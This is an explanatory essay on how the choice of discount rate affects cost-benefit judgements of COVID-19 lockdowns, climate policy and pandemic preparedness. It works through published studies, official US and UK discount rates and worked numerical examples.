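Discounting matters for deaths even if an epidemic lasts only a year, because the victims would have lived on after it. By the formula given earlier, a person's T remaining years of life have a present value of (1 − exp(−rT))/r, which cannot exceed 1/r however large T is. This limit is 28.6 years at 3.5% a year and 2.7 years at 36.5% a year (0.1% a day).

| Years of life left | No discounting | 3.5% a year | 36.5% a year (0.1% a day) |
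|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 21.5 | 2.7 |

At the daily rate, the death of someone with 40 years left counts for barely more than the death of someone with ten, so a planner who takes this rate from experiments would make almost no distinction between young and old victims. With a hyperbolic curve that starts at 1% a day, losing 40 years would count 1.4 times as much as losing ten.

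An ordinary discount rate can also change the ranking of policies that protect different ages. Suppose a country has enough vaccine to save either 100 people with ten years left or 30 people with 40 years left. Without discounting, the younger group would gain 1,200 years and the older group 1,000. At 3.5% a year, the younger group would gain 646 discounted years and the older group 844. The recommendation switches from the younger group to the older group at a rate of about 1.3% a year.

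Yang and Qi count 14.24 lost years for each death and value each year at GDP per head, without discounting. Discounting at 5% a year would reduce the lost years to 10.2 and, in their high-income economy, the cost of a death from $687,000 to $491,000. At 0.1% a day, the figures would be 2.7 years and $131,000.

Whether discounting would change Yang and Qi's advice depends on how many infected people die. Quarantining one person for 14 days costs $8,330. If 1% of infected people die, as Yang and Qi intend for the original virus, this is worthwhile if it prevents at least 0.67 infections without discounting, 0.79 at a discount rate of 5% a year, and 1.2 at 0.1% a day. But their equations apply the 1% to every day of an 18-day illness, so 18% of infected people die in the model. With that many deaths, preventing 0.06 infections is enough without discounting, and 0.28 at 0.1% a day. The higher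 death rate probably contributes more than the missing discount rate to their finding that strict control suits the original virus.

A higher discount rate can raise the value of an old person's life, depending on what the planner holds fixed. If the planner pays a set price per QALY, a higher rate reduces the weight given to every death. If the planner instead starts from the value of a statistical life, they divide it by the discounted years an average person has left, so a higher rate makes each year more valuable. Australian government guidance sets the value of a statistical life at 4.9 million Australian dollars, for someone with about 40 years left. The table applies both methods to a victim with five years left.

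| Discount rate | Death valued at $100,000 per year of life | Value of a year if 40 years are worth $4.9 million | Death valued at that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $122,500 | $610,000 |
| 3% a year | $464,000 | $210,000 | $980,000 |
| 36.5% a year | $230,000 | $1.8 million | $4.1 million |

Studies of COVID-19 differ on whether to count lives or years of life. *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020), an analysis of the first British lockdown, recommends comparing the two at least as a test, because the virus is far more likely to kill older people. A very high discount rate nearly removes the difference, since five remaining years are then worth 84% as much as forty.

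### Deaths and discounting in cost-benefit studies

Two studies by the economist Martin Lally estimate what Australia paid for each QALY that its lockdowns saved, compared with a milder policy of limiting large gatherings, isolating cases and protecting people at high risk. In the published version, Lally (2022), in *A cost–benefit analysis of COVID-19 lockdowns in Australia*, estimates that the milder policy would have led to between 11,500 and 40,000 more deaths. He assumes that each victim had five years left, reduces these by 20% for poor health, and attributes 40% of the forecast loss of GDP to the lockdowns. After subtracting $6.8 billion for work that infected people would have missed and $9.6 billion for medical care, the cost per QALY is at least

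($175 billion − $6.8 billion − $9.6 billion)/(40,000 × 5 × 0.8) = $990,000

Australian health economists often use a limit of $100,000 per QALY, so he concludes that the lockdowns were not justified.

Lally discounts neither the years of life nor the lost GDP. He rejects another researcher's discounting of the years because, he says, it does not seem to be standard practice among health economists, but it is common. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19*, a model of lockdowns in four European countries, discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year, following Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost. Lally reports that New Zealand's drug-buying agency recommends 3.5% for all costs and benefits. *Cost-benefit analysis of vaccination* applies the same rate both to the delay before the death that a vaccine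 prevents and to the years that person would otherwise have lost. If the death would have come ten years into the programme and taken 40 years of life, preventing it counts as 15.2 years, against 21.5 if it would have come at once.

Lally estimates that discounting at 0.9%, an Australian government bond rate, would reduce the average loss from 4.7 years to 3.9. The victims' ages in his table imply a loss of about 4.4 years at that rate, and a loss of 3.9 years would require a rate of about 3%.

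*The Costs and Benefits of COVID-19 Lockdowns in Australia* (Lally, 2021), a working paper, contains enough detail to repeat the calculation with other rates. It spreads the GDP losses over five financial years, at 2.5%, 4.6%, 4.1%, 4.9% and 5.2% of a year's GDP. If the first year is counted in full, a rate of 3.5% reduces the total loss by 8% and a rate of 36.5% reduces it by 51%. When the years of life are discounted separately for each age group, Lally's five years become 4.1 at the lower rate and 1.5 at the higher. The table applies both changes to the formula above, treats all the deaths as immediate and keeps the $16.4 billion of savings fixed.

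| Extra deaths without lockdowns | No discounting | 3.5% a year | 36.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,500 (Lally's lower estimate) | $3.4 million | $3.9 million | $4.9 million |
| 40,000 (Lally's upper estimate) | $990,000 | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |
| 114,000 (Bailey and West) | $350,000 | $390,000 | $500,000 |
| 260,000 (Kompas and colleagues, if nobody took precautions) | $150,000 | $170,000 | $220,000 |

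The assumed number of deaths affects the cost per QALY far more than the discount rate does. The cost falls by a factor of more than 20 between the top and bottom rows, whereas the highest discount rate raises it by less than half. Discounting makes lockdowns look worse here because the years of life saved lie further in the future than most of the GDP losses. If the planner discounted only the years of life, the effect would be larger, and a 3.5% rate would raise the $990,000 figure to $1.2 million.

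Lally has good reasons to distrust the highest death figures. They come from models in which people do not become more careful as deaths rise, and no European country came close to the death rate that Bailey and West predicted for the milder policy. He bases his own estimates on death rates in Europe and the Americas, adjusted for differences such as population density and land borders. But his upper estimate contains an error. He assumes at most 18,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and one and a half times as many in 2021, which adds up to 45,000, not the 41,000 he uses. Correcting the error lowers the cost per QALY to about $900,000, nearly as large a change as discounting at 3.5% makes.

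The share of GDP losses he attributes to lockdowns also matters more than the discount rate. In the studies he cites, that share ranges from 12% to 57%, which would make the cost per QALY $225,000 at the low end and $1.5 million at the high end.

The discount rate can change the recommendation when a policy's cost is close to the limit. Lally also considers a later outbreak that a country could contain by locking down a region that produces 10% of its GDP. He puts the cost at $95,000 per QALY, just inside the limit. Discounting the years of life at 3.5% raises it to $117,000, which would reverse the advice. Discounting the GDP losses as well brings it back to $99,000. Discounting only one side of the comparison can therefore give the wrong answer even at a sensible rate.

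British studies show the same dependence on the number of deaths prevented. Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID-19*, compared the GDP that the United Kingdom lost in lockdown with the QALYs it saved, valuing each QALY at NICE's limit of £30,000. According to *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic*, they considered between 20,000 and 440,000 prevented deaths but had no solid evidence for the lower figure. Their lowest cost estimate was £200 billion. If each victim lost ten QALYs, lockdown cost £1 million per QALY if it prevented 20,000 deaths and about £45,000 if it prevented 440,000.

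If those ten QALYs are undiscounted, applying a rate of 3.5% raises the figures to £1.2 million and £54,000. All the figures exceed the £30,000 limit, with or without discounting. But NICE allows up to £50,000 per QALY for treatments at the end of life. By that limit, assuming the most deaths, the lockdown is worthwhile without discounting but not at 3.5%. A companion article, *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives* (Miles, Stedman and Heald, 2020), found that a QALY would have to be worth between £220,000 and £3.7 million to justify continuing the lockdown.

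*Exploratory comparison of Healthcare costs and benefits of the UK's Covid-19 response* leaves out the economic costs, and its results also depend heavily on how fast the disease would have spread without the response. It estimates that the British response up to July 2020 saved 3.17 million QALYs if each case would otherwise have infected 2.7 others, and 0.32 million if each would have infected 1.6.

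### Where the calculation stops

In *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, Kent (2020) found a larger problem than the choice of rate in the work of Miles and colleagues. Miles and colleagues compared a further 13 weeks of lockdown from mid-June 2020 with three ways of easing it, and counted only the deaths in those weeks. In their worst case, the epidemic ends the period with over 7,500 deaths a week and is still growing. Under lockdown, it ends with 13 a week and is shrinking. Kent points out that their method gives these two end states the same value.

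The cut-off works like a planning horizon of 91 days, and no discount rate in use has so drastic an effect. Kent estimates that easing for another 13 weeks from the worst case would cause 282,500 more deaths than locking down. At ten QALYs per death and £30,000 per QALY, the loss is about £85 billion. The cut-off reduces this to zero, whereas discounting would leave £83 billion at 5% a year or £71 billion at 0.1% a day, even if every one of those deaths fell in the last week.

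Miles and colleagues replied that a country with fewer past infections has more people who can still catch the disease, so it would suffer more harm when it later ended its lockdown. Kent agrees that this matters but thinks the later harm could fully offset the benefit of fewer earlier infections only if better treatments, vaccines and precautions were very unlikely. By June 2020, doctors knew that the steroid dexamethasone could save some patients.

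Kent also shows that changing the length of the planning period can reverse the recommended policy even when preferences stay the same. Suppose deaths rise by 15% in each week of easing and fall by 30% in each week of lockdown, and a week of lockdown does as much harm as the deaths in the week before the policy starts. Measured in units of those deaths, easing rather than locking down adds 0.45 in the first week and, if the planner has eased until then, 0.90 in the sixth. Both are less than the 1 unit of harm from a week of lockdown, so a planner who decides one week at a time eases every week. Over six weeks, however, easing leads to 10.1 units of deaths and lockdown to 2.1. Lockdown therefore prevents 8 units of deaths and does 6 units of harm, so a planner who makes a single decision at the start locks down throughout. The weekly decisions go wrong because each ignores the deaths that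 a larger epidemic causes in later weeks.

### Lasting illness and lost schooling

Kent also objects that Miles and colleagues leave out the harm to survivors. He guesses that if 2% of patients lost a fifth of their quality of life for five years and then died two years early, this would add about ten lost QALYs for every death, as many as the death itself. Lally assumes that slow recoveries last nine weeks on average, calculates that they would add only 4% to the QALYs lost, and leaves them out as too small to matter.

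Discounting reduces Kent's estimate more than it reduces the estimated loss from old people's deaths, because the two lost years of life are so far in the future. If the survivors would otherwise have lived another 32 years, the ten QALYs become 5.3 at 3.5% a year and 1.5 at 0.1% a day. A high discount rate therefore weakens the case for a lockdown when the worst effects of the disease are chronic.

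A higher discount rate strengthens the case for a lockdown when the lockdown itself causes the lasting harm. Lally lists disrupted education among the costs he could not quantify. Suppose that closing schools lowers a pupil's income by £300 a year over a 40-year working life that starts in ten years. The table shows the total cost for a million pupils and how many deaths the closure would have to prevent to offset it, if each person who died would otherwise have lived ten more years and a year of life is worth £30,000.

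| Discount rate | Lost earnings of a million pupils | Deaths the closure has to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | £12 billion | 40,000 |
| 3.5% a year | £4.6 billion | 18,000 |
| 5% a year | £3.1 billion | 13,300 |
| 36.5% a year (0.1% a day) | £21 million | 270 |

A planner using the daily discount rate taken from experiments would close schools to prevent a few hundred deaths, but one using 3.5% a year would do so only to prevent 18,000. Moving from 3.5% to 5% hardly affects the costs within the epidemic, but it still changes by a quarter the number of deaths that closure must prevent to be justified.

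## Which rate to use for effects that last for decades

Economists have argued most about the discount rate over climate change, where the costs of acting fall now and most of the benefits come after fifty years or more. Preparing for pandemics raises the same question, because a government that builds a vaccine factory today may not need it until today's children are old.

### Stern and Nordhaus

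In a 2006 review for the British government, Stern called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Nordhaus, who built the climate model RICE, recommended small cuts at first and larger ones later. The discount rate explains much of the difference. Both used the Ramsey rule, in which the rate for money is ρ + ηg, but with different values.

Stern set pure time preference (ρ) at 0.1% a year, the elasticity of marginal utility (η) at 1 and growth (g) at 1.3%, which gives the 1.4% a year that Jamison and Jamison report in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*. RICE uses 1.5% for ρ and 1.5 for η. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2019) report in *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy* that raising ρ to 3.5% in RICE produces a discount rate of 7% for money, which implies growth of about 2.33% a year at the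 start of the model. With the usual ρ of 1.5%, the rate is 5%.

The table shows what a loss of £1 billion in 100 years is worth today. The last two rows mix the two sets of numbers.

| Parameters | ρ | η | g | Rate for money | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £247 million |
| Nordhaus (RICE) | 1.5% | 1.5 | 2.33% | 5.0% | £6.7 million |
| Nordhaus with Stern's ρ | 0.1% | 1.5 | 2.33% | 3.6% | £27 million |
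| Nordhaus with Stern's η and g | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | £61 million |

Stern would spend 37 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss. Their different rates of pure time preference account for a factor of about 4, and their different assumptions about growth and the value of extra money account for a factor of 9. Two planners who don't discount future wellbeing can therefore still disagree widely about a distant loss of money. Nordhaus's 5% rate applies only to the start of the model, and would fall to 3.45% if growth later slowed to Stern's 1.3%.

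Stern thought wellbeing should not be discounted because of its date alone, and he included the 0.1% only for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose values that reproduce the returns people earn on investments. His approach applies the opportunity-cost argument over a century, which would require someone to keep the money invested for 100 years and then pay the people who suffer the loss.

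For deaths the comparison changes, because people usually put a higher money value on a year of life as they get richer. If that value rises in step with income, growth partly cancels out of the Ramsey rule and the rate for deaths is

ρ + (η − 1)g

which is 0.1% on Stern's numbers and about 2.7% on Nordhaus's. A death in a pandemic 100 years from now then counts for 90% of a death today on Stern's numbers and 7% on Nordhaus's. Stern's growth assumption drops out entirely, so for him the weight depends only on pure time preference.

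### Policies that pay off early

Scovronick and colleagues found a case where the choice of rate matters much less. They added the effects of air pollution to RICE and calculated how far the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions. Burning less fuel puts fewer particles into the air, so fewer people die in the years that follow. The particles also cool the planet, and the model counts the loss of that cooling as a harm.

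With ρ at 1.5% and health left out, the best policy cuts emissions by 24% in 2030 and 35% in 2050, and its global costs exceed its benefits for much of the century. Including health raises the best cuts to 36% and 52%, and global benefits then exceed costs from the start. Counting health still raised the best cuts substantially when Scovronick and colleagues lowered ρ to 0.1%. The increase was even larger when they raised ρ to 3.5%, because an impatient planner cares mainly about current air quality.

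If a policy's benefits exceed its costs in every year, its total net benefit is positive at any discount rate, since no rate gives a year a negative weight. The rate can still affect how far the planner goes beyond that policy. Scovronick and colleagues valued a year of life at two years of average consumption, and this value also affected how far the planner went. At eight to sixteen years, which is closer to the usual value of a statistical life, the health benefits were four to eleven times as large, and the best policy would probably limit warming to 2 °C.

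Better ventilation in schools and hospitals would slow a new virus and also prevent colds and flu every winter. If the savings from fewer winter infections cover the yearly cost, the government can install it without settling how much to discount the next pandemic. A stockpile of protective suits offers no such savings until a pandemic comes.

### Averaging over two possible rates

Where the rate does matter, a planner may not know which one is right. Suppose the correct rate for the next few centuries is either 1% or 7% a year, and the planner thinks each equally likely. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that the planner should average the discount factors instead of averaging the rates, which would give 4%.

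For example, if the rate is 1%, the planner has to set aside £368 today to cover a loss of £1,000 in 100 years. If the rate is 7%, 91 pence is enough. The average of these two amounts is £184, whereas discounting at the average rate of 4% gives £18. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Constant rate that gives the average weight |
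|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 years | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | 0.135 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.3% |

As in the earlier average of patient and impatient people, the lower rate has more influence over longer horizons. Brody and Hughston (2018) show more generally, in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, that averaging any finite number of constant rates produces a rate that approaches the lowest of them.

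The argument holds only if uncertainty about the rate lasts. If the rate were drawn independently each year, with an even chance of 1% or 7%, the average weight would shrink by 3.96% every year, so the effective discount rate would never fall.

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a planner could ask what £1 invested today will be worth in 100 years, instead of what a future £1 is worth today. It grows to £2.72 at 1% and £1,097 at 7%. The average is £550, which is what a constant rate of 6.3% would produce, so the same uncertainty now gives a rate that rises towards the highest possibility. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010. An extra pound does not do equal good at the two interest rates, and once the planner allows for that, both calculations give the same rate, which falls towards its lowest possible value.

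### Why the curve looks hyperbolic

With more than two possible rates, the average can match the hyperbolic formula exactly. Brody and Hughston suppose that people hold many different views about the right rate, with low rates the most common and higher ones progressively rarer. If the views follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average weight at delay t is

1/(1 + mt)

The weight on a loss t years away, 1/(1 + mt), follows the curve that psychologists fit to impatient choices, with m in place of k. With m at 4% a year, a loss 100 years away has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.018 at a constant rate of 4%.

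Yet the curve comes from disagreement rather than impatience, since each person's own rate is constant. The average rate also falls much more slowly. It takes 25 years to halve with m at 4% a year, whereas an impatient person's rate takes 100 days with k at 1% a day. A government that adopts a falling rate because it is uncertain about the next century therefore has no reason to discount next month at 1% a day. Likewise, an experiment in which students prefer $15 today to $20 next month is no evidence for a falling rate on climate damage.

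Averaging different people's views is also harder to justify than averaging over one planner's uncertainty. Future investment returns, for example, will eventually be known, but a dispute about how much later generations matter may have no factual answer. Jamison and Jamison point out that averaging gives great weight to whoever discounts least. If one person in a thousand uses a rate of zero, a permanent benefit has an infinite average value, whatever rates the other 999 use.

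Jamison and Jamison propose averaging the constant rates that would give a permanent yearly benefit the same total value as each person's own discounting does. For two people who use 1% and 7%, the average is 4%, so £1 million a year forever is worth £25 million. Averaging the two people's discount factors instead makes it worth £57 million. Jamison and Jamison's method still produces a falling rate, but it limits the total influence of the more patient person.

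### The objection that plans will change

A falling rate can lead to time inconsistency. Suppose a government in 2026 considers paying, in 2076, for a measure that prevents a loss of £100 million in 2126. The average weights in the table are 0.318 for 2076 and 0.184 for 2126, so the measure is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.184/0.318 of the loss, or £58 million. When 2076 arrives, a government that applies the same weights starting from that year gives a loss fifty years away a weight of 0.318, so it will pay no more than £32 million. It would cancel a £45 million measure that the earlier government had planned.

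Brody and Hughston prove that if the weight depends only on the delay, only a constant rate avoids this. But they argue that a government need not accept that condition. In a bond market, the rate for a loan from 2076 to 2126 can differ from the rate for a loan over the next fifty years, and investors can agree to both without contradicting themselves. Likewise, a government can keep its original weights, as in the earlier closure example, and carry out the plan in 2076.

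The other reply is that the government will have learned something by 2076. If the rate turns out to be 1%, preventing the loss is worth £61 million and the government should pay the £45 million. If it turns out to be 7%, preventing the loss is worth only £3 million and the government should cancel. Cancelling would then be a response to new information, not time inconsistency. This reply does not work when the falling rate comes from disagreement about ethics, because fifty years may pass without anyone learning who was right.

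### What experts recommend

In 2001, Weitzman applied the averaging method to a survey of 2,160 economists, whom he asked what rate they would use to discount the effects of climate change policies. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Fitting a smooth curve to the answers and averaging the discount factors gives a rate that starts at 4% a year and falls to 1.9% after fifty years and 1.2% after a hundred. Weitzman converted this declining rate into a stepped schedule that ends at zero, which again gives any permanent benefit an infinite value.

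Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a more detailed survey of more than 200 experts in 2018. The median recommended rate for long-term public projects was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Over 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. They agreed less about the reasons for their rates. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Only a minority recommended an overall rate that matched the one the Ramsey rule gives when applied to their other answers.

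The surveys imply nearly the same weights for long delays, even though the average rate in one is twice that in the other. A loss 100 years away has a weight of 0.12 on the curve fitted to Weitzman's answers and 0.14 at a constant 2%. At a constant 4%, the weight would be only 0.02.

### Official rates in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, sets the rates that American agencies use. Its Circular A-4 covers regulations, and its Circular A-94 covers federal programmes and spending. Under the 2003 version of A-4, agencies should report results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects how people trade present for future consumption, and the 7% rate reflects the return on private capital.

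In November 2023, OMB replaced both figures with a single default rate of 2.0%. OMB (2023) started from the average return on ten-year government bonds over thirty years, which was 1.7% after inflation, and added 0.3 points to switch to a different measure of inflation. For the distant future, it followed Weitzman's approach by simulating 100,000 possible paths for interest rates, averaging the discount factors and calculating the rates implied by the averages. The default rate stays at 2.0% until 2079 and then falls in steps to 1.1% by 2164. Because OMB attached each rate to calendar years and not to delays, the schedule by itself did not create the inconsistency described above, although OMB planned to revise it every three years.

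Most of the nine outside reviewers whom OMB asked to comment on the draft thought its new approach to discounting ill-advised, according to one of them in *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025). *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that agencies began applying the new version to proposed rules in March 2024 and that OMB withdrew it in February 2025. An executive order that President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), had required OMB to bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February and listed no later memorandum on A-4 through June 2026, so the rates for regulations are again 3% and 7%.

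The rate for spending programmes also changed in April, when OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 version of the circular and restored the 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7%. OMB also publishes separate rates each year for choosing the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, such as leasing or buying a warehouse, and OMB (2026) updated them in March. A rule on ventilation in nursing homes would therefore be assessed at 3% and 7%, a federal vaccine factory at 7%, and the choice between two ways of storing the vaccine at the yearly rates.

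The choice of rate can matter a great deal for slow-acting health measures. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024), written under President Biden in defence of the lower rate, gives the example of the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. Children receive it at about ten, but the median age at diagnosis is fifty. The vaccine reduces the cancer by 90% at a fairly low price, yet it might fail a cost-benefit test at 7%. A benefit forty years away has a weight of 0.45 at 2%, 0.30 at 3% and 0.06 at 7%.

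### Official rates in Britain, and whether health gets its own

The Green Book is the British Treasury's guide to judging public projects. *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition, sets the discount rate at 3.5% a year after inflation for short-term proposals. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 the Treasury has ignored effects beyond 125 years. Until 2003 the Green Book based its rate on the return on private capital, which is still the basis of the 7% rate in the United States.

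The 3.5% comes from an extended Ramsey rule, which the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* writes as

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1%

where δ and μ correspond to ρ and η. The last term, L, allows for catastrophes that could wipe out a project's benefits. That makes sense for a railway, which might not survive one. It suits pandemic preparation less well, because a vaccine factory is most useful in just the kind of disaster that L treats as a reason to care less about the future.

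These rules may change. The Treasury asked for a review because it wanted "a fair view of the long-term benefits" of major investments. CETEx (2026), a research centre that responded to the review, quotes this reasoning from the government. Freeman and Groom (2026), as independent advisers, completed the technical annexes to the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* on 30 June. The Treasury has published a response on its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* page, so anyone using the British rates should check for a newer edition of the guidance.

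British guidance has used different rates for health. The 2022 Green Book discounted health and lives at 1.5%, leaving out the 2% for growth, on the ground that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. NICE normally discounts both costs and health at 3.5%, but its 2022 manual allows 1.5% for both in special cases, such as a treatment that restores people who would otherwise die to nearly full health for a very long time. Like NICE, the restored American circular on regulations discounts health at the same rate as money.

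Holmes and Hughes (2019), in *Challenges for Economic Evaluation of Health Care Strategies to Contain Antimicrobial Resistance*, argue that a discount rate of 3.5% may be too high for measures that keep antibiotics effective. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic today accepts a small loss in health for one patient so that the drug still works for patients decades later. Holmes and Hughes suggest that a rate of zero, or in some circumstances a negative rate, may be more suitable for the health effects. They add that researchers are exploring separate rates for costs and health effects in studies of vaccination.

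### A preparedness programme at three rates

To see when these differences matter, suppose a country of 50 million people can pay a fixed sum every year for a programme that would halve deaths in a severe pandemic that would otherwise kill 1% of the population. The programme would save 250,000 people, each of whom would live another ten years, and a year of life is valued at £30,000.

The yearly probability of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity can come from a tournament used in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), in which forecasters and specialists debated that risk. For 2030 to 2050, the median answers of people with a record of accurate forecasting imply about 0.06% a year for natural pandemics and another 0.06% for engineered ones. The total is 0.12% a year, or about one such pandemic every 830 years.

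The expected benefit each year is

b = 0.0012 × 250,000 × £30,000 × (discounted years of life per victim)

If the programme costs c a year and yields benefits worth b a year, its total costs are worth c/r and its total benefits b/r, where r is the discount rate. The programme is therefore worthwhile when b exceeds c, whatever the rate. The rate affects b only through the ten years of life, which count as 9.1 years at 2%, 8.4 at 3.5% and 7.2 at 7%.

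| Discount rate | Highest worthwhile yearly cost if protection starts at once | Highest worthwhile yearly cost if protection starts after ten years | Highest worthwhile one-off cost, with protection at once and no yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £82 million | £67 million | £4.1 billion |
| 3.5% | £76 million | £54 million | £2.2 billion |
| 7% | £65 million | £32 million | £0.9 billion |

A programme costing £60 million a year passes at all three rates if each year's spending protects against a pandemic in that same year, as with stockpiled masks. If protection begins after ten years of spending on training staff and developing vaccines, the programme passes only at 2%. If the whole cost comes at the start, as with a factory that needs little upkeep, it is worth spending more than four times as much at 2% as at 7%.

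The tournament's specialists in biological risk gave much higher probabilities, which add up to 0.56% a year. Using them makes every figure in the table 4.7 times as large, and even at a 7% discount rate with a ten-year wait, the programme is worth up to £150 million a year. For a steady programme, the disagreement about the probability matters far more than the choice between discount rates of 2% and 7%.

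Giving health its own rate also matters more than that choice. If the planner discounts costs at 3.5% and health at 1.5%, as the 2022 Green Book did, the programme that works at once is worth £195 million a year instead of £76 million. Most of the increase comes from pandemics many decades away. A planner who uses 3.5% for both assumes that a year of life will still be worth £30,000 in a century, when the country may be seven times as rich.

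### Discounting for the difficulty of forecasting

Clancy needed a discount rate for a different problem, whether to speed up science. Faster research makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy saw few ethical reasons to count future people for less, so applied no pure time preference, but still discounted at 2% a year because today's trends may stop being a useful guide to the effects of research.

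The 2% is a yearly chance that the world changes so much that nobody can predict the effect of today's policy. Clancy adds up three risks:

- 1.6% for artificial intelligence that transforms the economy
- 0.08% for human extinction from other causes
- 0.3% for a break in long-run economic growth, like one in the 1930s

The chance that the old trends still hold is 36% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred. New forecasts should change these estimates, as they should for the arrival of a vaccine.

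The estimate is very uncertain. Answers from the same forecasting tournament imply only 0.05% to 0.7% a year, and Clancy reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses 1.4% for a similar purpose. The figure for artificial intelligence assumes a 27.5% chance of a transformation by 2043, but many forecasters now expect one sooner. A 50% chance within ten years would mean 6.7% a year for that risk alone.

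In the preparedness example, the forecasting rate doesn't affect whether a yearly programme is worthwhile if it works immediately and the government can cancel it when the world changes, because the expected costs and benefits shrink together. It does matter for a factory, where adding 2 percentage points to a rate of 3.5% lowers the highest worthwhile one-off cost from £2.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The lower figure could be too pessimistic, since a factory might still save lives in a world that nobody can now predict.

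In Clancy's study, a higher forecasting rate weakens the case for faster science, because the dangers could arrive in about fifteen years and many of the benefits would take longer. Even at 2%, the benefits outweigh the dangers if extinction is left aside. In the study's preferred model, science is worth accelerating as long as the new dangers kill fewer than 0.12% of people a year. The good forecasters' answers imply that the dangers would kill an extra 0.002% of people a year, and the specialists' answers imply 0.04%.

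Clancy's discount rate, like the extinction discount that Growiec and Prettner describe, stops working when the policy itself changes the risk. It assumes that the chance of leaving the familiar world is the same whether or not science speeds up. This assumption cannot hold if faster science might lead to an engineered virus that ends civilisation, so Clancy models extinction separately and asks how much the long-run future is worth. In one version of the model that uses the specialists' forecasts, speeding up science is a mistake if that future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.
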